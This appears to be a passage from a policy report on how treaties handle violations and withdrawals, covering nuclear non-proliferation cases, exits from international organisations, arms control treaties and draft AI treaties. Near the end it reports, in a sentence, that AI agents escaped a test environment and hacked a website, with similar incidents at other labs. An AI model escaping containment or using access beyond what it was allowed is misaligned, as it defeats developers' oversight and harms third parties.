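The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, as Fluegel (2025) reports. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* notes that this seemed to reverse two decades of opposition, but that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation questioned references to legally binding verification.

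CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons. As with gas, it is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the treaty and how much from armies' doubts about a weapon that is slow and hard to control. The restraint has also been incomplete. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) states that Russia and North Korea, both parties to the convention, have active offensive programmes.

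### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and requires them to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which it declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check that none has gone missing. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

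Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards and had not yet started up. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then began a large secret effort to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that the bombing made Iraq determined to pursue a nuclear programme that had been drifting.

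For most of the next decade Iraq passed its inspections. IAEA staff regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main nuclear centre, to check the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. They uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to open every site. Iraqi guards once fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Many estimates at the time put Iraq within one to three years of a bomb.

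The discovery led to stronger inspections, just as Iraq's gas attacks had strengthened the ban on chemical weapons. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information, access at short notice and the right to take environmental samples in more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it.

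### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. It should have concluded a safeguards agreement within eighteen months but took more than six years. North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and found within months, through laboratory analysis of samples, that it had done so several times.

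In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which passed a resolution calling on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

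The dispute nearly led to war in 1994, when the United States considered bombing the reactor that produced the plutonium. Instead, the two governments agreed in October that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and broke down after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice, since it had already used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

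The other parties knew of the violation ten years before North Korea left the treaty, so slow detection cannot explain this failure. The available punishments were too dangerous or too weak. Military action could have led North Korea to shell Seoul, which was within range of its artillery, and China did not want sanctions so severe that North Korea might collapse. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

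### Why no wave of exits followed

No country followed North Korea out of the NPT, though many analysts had feared that Japan, South Korea and others would. Part of the reason is that these countries had more to lose. Japan and South Korea ran many nuclear power stations on imported uranium, which suppliers provide only for peaceful use, and their economies depended on trade. North Korea had little nuclear power or trade.

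American pressure had also worked on allies before. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both began secret weapons programmes, and both backed down when the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look ineffective because the countries most vulnerable to them are deterred before they start a weapons programme. The governments that go ahead mostly depend little on the United States, so sanctions on them visibly fail. This selection effect hides the success of enforcement, whereas the one that Downs and colleagues describe makes a clean record of compliance look better than it is.

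Security guarantees offer a different explanation, since a state that expects a nuclear power to defend it has less reason to want its own bomb. In the repeated game this lowers the temptation to cheat, so the treaty can survive slower detection. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, and it repeated the promise to Japan and South Korea within days of North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber find in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with such guarantees are less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

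A security guarantee is hard to separate from the threat to withdraw it, because both come from the same ally. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s partly to keep American protection. Guarantees are not always sufficient or necessary. Britain and France built nuclear weapons before the NPT existed, despite their alliance with the United States, while Brazil and Switzerland have no nuclear protector and have not built a bomb.

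A weak security guarantee may not reassure anyone. In 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders but not to defend them. Ukraine has stayed in the treaty despite two Russian invasions. Opinion polls regularly show that about 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

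### Iran's programme and the 2015 deal

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then established that the country had been hiding nuclear work since the mid-1980s. The table compares Iran's case with the earlier violations.

| State | Start of the violation | Firm evidence | Main source of the evidence |
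|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (biological) | 1975 | 1989 | Defector |
| Iraq (nuclear) | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after a war |
| North Korea (nuclear) | About 1989 | 1992 | Routine inspectors' samples |
| Iran (nuclear) | Mid-1980s | 2002–2003 | Opposition group, then inspectors |

Routine inspection uncovered only one of these programmes, and the state running it left the treaty. But the list omits any violations that remain undiscovered or that governments never attempted for fear of inspectors. In Iran's case, inspectors also turned an accusation by the government's enemies into evidence that other states could accept.

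The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, with Russian and Chinese support. Iran still increased its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000 by 2013. American and European restrictions on its oil exports and banks did much more damage to its economy than the Council's sanctions did.

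In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It agreed to cut its working centrifuges to about 5,000, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also accepted the Additional Protocol provisionally. In return the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before.

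The Iran nuclear deal is good evidence for combining punishment with inspection and a reward. Sanctions alone had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, but under the deal the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran complied for another year and then broke the limits in stages. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

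### Strikes, war and lost access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to an IAEA report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that nothing allows a state to suspend its safeguards agreement.

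That September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November 2025, after the board passed another resolution against it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and beginning a longer war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to Iran's other nuclear facilities. The IAEA therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material.

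The IAEA's statute requires its board to report a state to the Security Council once the board has found a violation. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the board delayed its report on Iran for fifteen months to give the country time to cooperate. The board made the report on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) also describes their support as unlikely. In the view of western governments, the main UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier, so the Council had less left to threaten.

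On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access for inspectors and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has set several conditions for their return. A deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA must first condemn the attacks.

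Iranian politicians have also threatened to leave the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in March 2026, while parliament was not meeting because of the war, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal, and it supports a new nuclear partnership with friendly countries. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the bill's sponsors relied on Article 10 of the treaty, which lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

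Another bill followed the referral in September. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that membership brought Iran "nothing but losses". By October lawmakers had signed ten such proposals. In November the chairman of the parliament's security committee said parliament would pass a withdrawal bill quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave the treaty, according to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site.

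The leaders had not done so by 5 December 2026. That day Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said that Iran was still a member of the NPT and was not considering withdrawal, but that there was a debate about changing its nuclear doctrine, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had said that Russia and China opposed such a change, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). The NPT still legally binds Iran, but Iran refuses most of the inspections that membership requires, so other states can no longer tell whether the treaty affects what Iran does with its uranium.

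### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, and this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russia had occupied.

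At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the main obstacle to consensus was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

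Besides the quarrel over Iran, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. States without nuclear weapons have long complained that they keep their treaty commitments while the nuclear powers neglect theirs.

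Viet called the third failure disastrous for the treaty. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that a failed conference does not release anyone from their obligations under it. The NPT still has 191 parties, which will hold their next review in 2031, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Conferences in 1980 and 1990 also failed to agree on a final document, yet the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Because any party can block consensus, these meetings are a better measure of how much governments disagree than of whether they intend to leave.

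### What the attacks on Iran taught other states

Supporters of enforcement can point to a strong overall record. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. Today there are nine, and North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT and then built a nuclear weapon. War and intrusive inspections ended Iraq's programme, and Iran had not tested a weapon more than twenty years after Natanz was exposed. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) finds that NPT members are less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the greater likelihood that states with little interest in them will join. This finding is evidence for the treaty as a whole, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from punishment.

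The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that Iran brought the attacks on itself. It says that no civilian programme needed so much highly enriched uranium, and that openness is the best protection against attack because a government with nothing to hide can prove it.

Critics of the attacks draw the opposite lesson. Araghchi complained on 5 December that NPT membership "did not protect our programme" (Ghanem 2026, *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*). Other governments can compare Iran with North Korea, which left the treaty, built nuclear weapons, and has not suffered an attack on its nuclear sites. They can also look at Iraq and Libya. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after UN inspectors had spent nearly four months there without finding an active weapons programme. Libya gave up its nuclear programme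 later that year, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its government.

This criticism overstates what the NPT offers. Its members never promised to defend one another, and Iran was not in full compliance when Israel attacked, since the IAEA had found it in violation the day before. But the treaty does give a government a way to show that its programme is peaceful, and this is less useful if inspections also help an enemy choose targets. Iran's mission in Vienna accused the IAEA of giving such help in November 2026.

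Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but may make itself vulnerable by doing so. If no level of openness both satisfies its rival and keeps it safe, the two sides cannot reach an agreement. Openness is more dangerous when a rival is ready to attack, so a government that uses force against an inspected programme may make later inspections harder to negotiate.

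Iranian officials also find the timing suspicious. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that the 2025 attacks began a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in violation, and that the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported activity near the bombed sites. Israel and the United States must have planned such large operations well in advance, so the timing does not show that the IAEA cooperated with them. Even so, other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors exposes them to accusations that could precede a war.

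The attacks made it harder for Iran to produce a weapon quickly, but also harder for anyone to notice if it tried. They destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, and in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran was trying to rebuild them. But before June 2025 inspectors could closely track Iran's most dangerous material. By November 2026 they had been unable to do so for about eighteen months, although the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site. After the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, secret nuclear work went undetected for most of a decade.

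The threat of further attacks may be one reason Iran has not left the treaty. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues in the journal *Middle East Policy* that Iran would be especially vulnerable between announcing its exit and having a usable deterrent, and would lose valuable legal and diplomatic protection. If Iran's leaders agree, force is helping to keep Iran in the treaty, but it is also giving them a reason to refuse inspections.

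It is too early to know whether other states have learned to distrust membership. A government that distrusted it would probably decline the Additional Protocol, build up its stock of enriched uranium or look for a nuclear ally before it withdrew. States under American protection have less reason to take these steps than states in Iran's position. Iran had partnerships with Russia and China, but neither country entered the war on its side. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, three months after the first strikes on Iran. But the two governments had been negotiating it since before the strikes, and Israel had bombed Qatar, a neighbour of Saudi Arabia, the week before they signed.

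## When a leading member leaves

Most organisations that lose a member carry on. Governments often fear that one exit from a treaty will lead to others, especially if a powerful state leaves, and the League of Nations seems to justify that fear.

### What happens to organisations after an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used survival analysis to study 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. During that time 136 of them died, not counting those that merged or had a successor. An organisation that had just lost a member was not significantly more likely to die, even if several states had left together. Only 7 per cent of the deaths came after a withdrawal of any kind.

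Which state left mattered more. After a founding member announced its exit, an organisation's risk of ceasing to exist in the next year was about 5.3 times as high as usual. By contrast, exits by economically powerful states, such as those with one of the three largest economies among the members, were associated with the organisation's survival.

These results depend on very few deaths, because only 0.7 per cent of organisations died in an average year. There were 74 founder exits, so even a fivefold risk implies just two or three deaths in the following year. For the 100 exits by powerful states, the estimated risk is practically zero, which suggests that no organisation died in the year after one. But at the usual death rate, that would happen by chance about half the time. The result is fair evidence that such exits rarely kill an organisation quickly, but not that they help it survive.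 Neither finding is statistically significant if the exits are dated from when they took effect, usually about a year after the announcement.

The finding about exits in general is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from less than half to about six times the usual risk.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked at individual cases to explain how organisations survive the loss of a powerful member. Some organisations reform and win the state back. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, complaining about its budget, and returned twenty years later, after UNESCO had reformed. In other cases the state changes. South Africa left the UN's food agency in the 1960s as other members tried to punish it for apartheid, and rejoined in 1993.

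Reform can also persuade the remaining members to stay. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. After it cut its staff, Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight other countries followed by 2017 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). UNIDO still exists, but with fewer rich members.

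An organisation is most at risk if it neither reforms nor wins back the departing member. In 1991 Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite (aluminium ore), announced that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, a group of producing countries. The association later dissolved.

It is often unclear whether a member's exit caused an organisation to fail or was a symptom of its decline. Two founding members of the International Tin Council declined to sign its new agreement in 1982, but new technology was already reducing demand for tin. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it probably could not have done so even if both had signed.

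Organisations were more likely to survive when the departed state later came back. This does not show that returns help organisations survive, because a state can rejoin an organisation only if it still exists.

In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the departing states later returned, although their 2024 article put the share at 40 per cent. They estimate that governments carry out about a tenth of their threats to leave. One exit does not usually prompt others, but a powerful state's departure makes further exits more likely.

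### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The United States belongs to about ninety formal international organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name four, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies on the list are commissions, funds, coalitions or forums. Some, like the UN University, have no member states, so the United States can stop supporting them but has no membership to give up.

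The list leaves out the organisations in which the United States has most influence. Political scientist Brian Greenhill notes in *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* (Clary, 2026) that the country is staying in the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. American officials also want more influence in standard-setting UN bodies where they compete with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union, according to PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations*. Realists would expect this selectiveness, since a state has little reason to leave institutions it can steer.

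The exits also look small in budget terms. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, calculates that the United States has left 22 of the 160 organisations it reported funding in 2023. These 22 received 4 per cent of that funding, or less than 1 per cent excluding the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO. But the United States is also cutting its payments to organisations it has not left, and membership figures will not show that loss. IDDRI, a French policy institute, warns that total US contributions in 2026 could be a quarter of what they were in 2024.

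Since January the United States has completed its exit from the WHO, and it is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December. It was both a founder and a powerful member of each, and the statistical findings for those two kinds of member point in opposite directions. In September it also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*).

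Few governments have copied these exits. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it too would leave the WHO. Israel cut ties with three of the 66 bodies within a week of Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *Israel cuts ties with 3 global organisations after US withdrawal*. However, none of the three is a treaty organisation, and it was unclear how involved Israel had been in them.

American pressure has had a clearer effect than American example. The United States never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, but in July 2026 it began a campaign to persuade the court's members to leave. By 23 November, Chad, Venezuela, Tajikistan and Naoero (formerly Nauru) had started to withdraw, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had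 announced their exits in 2025, so seven of the court's 125 members are now leaving.

Chad announced its decision to leave four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to Associated Press' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Tajikistan also had its own reason to leave, since the court had criticised it in March for failing to arrest President Putin, whom the court wants for alleged war crimes, when he visited in 2025. A government that has broken a treaty may find leaving more attractive when a powerful state encourages it.

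### The Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. The United States has left twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until President Biden brought the country back. Its second took effect on 27 January 2026.

The Swiss climate ambassador, Félix Wertli, said in Swissinfo's *Five ways Trump’s climate rollback could affect the world* that no other country had announced its withdrawal and that the agreement still covered almost 90 per cent of global emissions. In June 2026 China, the European Union and Canada jointly hosted climate talks in Brussels, where China's environment minister said that the absence of some countries would not slow the work.

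The United States is also leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 and will be the first by any country, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. It could make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the convention, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Experts disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

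The convention's secretariat has about 450 staff, and the United States normally pays about a fifth of its core budget. When the Trump administration withheld the money in 2025, the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg replaced it, according to Sengupta's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*. The United States also failed to submit its emissions data that year, which Bloomberg could not replace, so the other parties have lost an official source of information about the world's second-largest emitter.

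The Paris Agreement has survived well in law and membership, partly because an American exit changes no other country's obligations. But this also limits its effect on behaviour. No party can lawfully threaten to relax its own target if another fails, as a party to an arms treaty can threaten to suspend a limit. IDDRI worries less about formal exits than about governments learning to take part only where it suits them.

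### Four arms treaties

When two rivals agree to limit their weapons, each accepts a limit in return for the other's, so the agreement ends if either leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had to omit two small organisations from their statistics because the withdrawals themselves ended the organisations. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, which ended in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and only Britain remained.

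**The Washington Naval Treaty** allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers considered this humiliating, and in the early 1930s their faction came to dominate the navy. Japan demanded equality, the others refused, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that would end the treaty for all five parties. Japan soon began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

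Britain, France and the United States tried to preserve some naval limits with a new treaty in 1936. It limited the size of individual ships but not of each fleet, and it let the parties raise those limits if a country outside the treaty exceeded them. In 1938 they raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons because Japan would not reveal its plans.

**The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** of 1972 survived for more than a decade after the Soviet Union broke it by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and abandoned START II, an arms treaty that had not taken effect. But the two governments had signed another agreement to reduce their warheads weeks before the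 ABM Treaty ended, so the withdrawal did not end arms control between them.

**The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Routine inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the charge, said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of its own violations.

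The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it left that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty had banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, although the United States said Russia had already deployed them. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

**New START**, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022, and the United States declared this a violation in January 2023. The next month Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty allowed a single extension,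 which the parties had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia had offered in September 2025 to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired in February 2026 he asked for a new one instead. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that month that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This political promise is not legally binding, and the two countries can no longer use the treaty's inspections and data exchanges to check each other's compliance.

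Some doubt about whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit arose before the treaty expired. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have exceeded the limit slightly during parts of 2024. Satellite images can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to let American submarines carry more missiles, but the navy could not commit any of the money before March 2026.

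### Whether the violations caused the endings

One way to judge a violation's importance is to ask whether the state that ended the treaty would have stayed without it.

| Treaty | Main violation | How it ended | Likely role of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval | Oversized ships, many of them undetected | Japan left to build a larger fleet | Almost none |
| ABM | Soviet radar, later removed | The US left to build missile defences | Almost none |
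| INF | Russian missile, never admitted | The US left, citing the missile | Partial cause |
| New START | Refusal of inspections, then suspension | Expired | Ended verification early and made a successor harder to agree |

The INF Treaty offers the best evidence that a violation can cause a leading member to leave. The United States had complained for years that Russia was violating the treaty, and its NATO allies agreed in December 2018. Without their agreement, the American exit would have met much more resistance in Europe.

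But the United States had another reason to leave, because China was not bound by the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated it if China had been a party. President Obama had accused Russia of the same violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty. Russia's missile probably affected when the United States left and who supported the decision, while China helps to explain why Trump was less interested than Obama in saving the treaty.

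The differences between the missile and the Krasnoyarsk radar suggest why the missile breach did more damage. The radar was a fixed building that satellites could see, and it was of little military use until the Soviet Union deployed missile defences. The Soviet government eventually admitted that breach. The 9M729 was mobile, ready to use and hard to distinguish from lawful missiles, and Russia did not admit a breach. This made persuasion harder, and the treaty no longer had inspectors who might have settled the dispute.

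These cases fit the realist explanation fairly well, because in the first three a major power wanted weapons that the treaty prohibited. They also support the emphasis on verification, because the INF and New START disputes became serious after inspections had stopped. However, worsening relations between Russia and the United States may explain both the disputes and, for New START, the failure to resume inspections. These cases can't show how often violations end a treaty, because all four treaties ended and the comparison leaves out any that recovered from a violation and still exist.

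### Wide membership and deep commitments

The two-party treaties demanded more than the Paris Agreement does. The INF Treaty required its parties to destroy a whole class of missiles while inspectors watched. Two governments can agree to such demanding terms more easily than 190 can, and each can respond directly if the other cheats. But a two-party treaty cannot survive if either one leaves.

A large membership does not remove this danger if many of the members are essential. Suppose each party has a 1 per cent chance of leaving in any year and a single exit ends the treaty. The treaty would last on average about 50 years with two parties, about 20 years with five parties, and between 5 and 6 years with twenty parties. The Paris Agreement is resilient because the other parties can continue if any one country leaves, not just because it has many parties.

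Drafters can sometimes make a treaty less dependent on one state. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, could take effect only if states with 85 per cent of the group's combined output ratified it, which gave the United States a veto in practice. After Trump withdrew the United States in 2017, the other eleven removed that condition, suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and brought the rest into force in 2018. They kept much of the agreement's depth because they still gained from trading with one another. Limits on weapons are harder to save this way because the state that leaves may be the one the others most need to restrain, as Britain, France and the United States found in 1936.

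Several members of a large treaty can also leave at around the same time when they face the same threat. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. More than 150 states remain, but the convention has lost several of the members with the strongest military reasons to use mines.

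Some governments try to combine wide membership with deeper commitments by letting smaller groups go further within a broad agreement. Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* suggests that coalitions on carbon pricing or heavy industry could support the Paris Agreement without global consensus. The broad agreement would then survive if any one coalition failed. But a coalition can restrain only the states that join it, and the states with the most to give up have the strongest reason to stay out.

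## What draft AI treaties say about violations

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. That convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In July 2026, all the UN's members met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes this as their first meeting dedicated to the subject.

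That month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI software. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission cited such cases in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*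 (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other directly. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Neither effort has yet produced a treaty text, so the detailed drafts all come from researchers.

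### Three drafts compared

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the most complete draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but concede that governments are not yet willing to do so. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps by which a computer trains a model. That is about a third of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

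To make these limits enforceable, each party would have 120 days to move every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to perform 10^24. The draft would also ban or control research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

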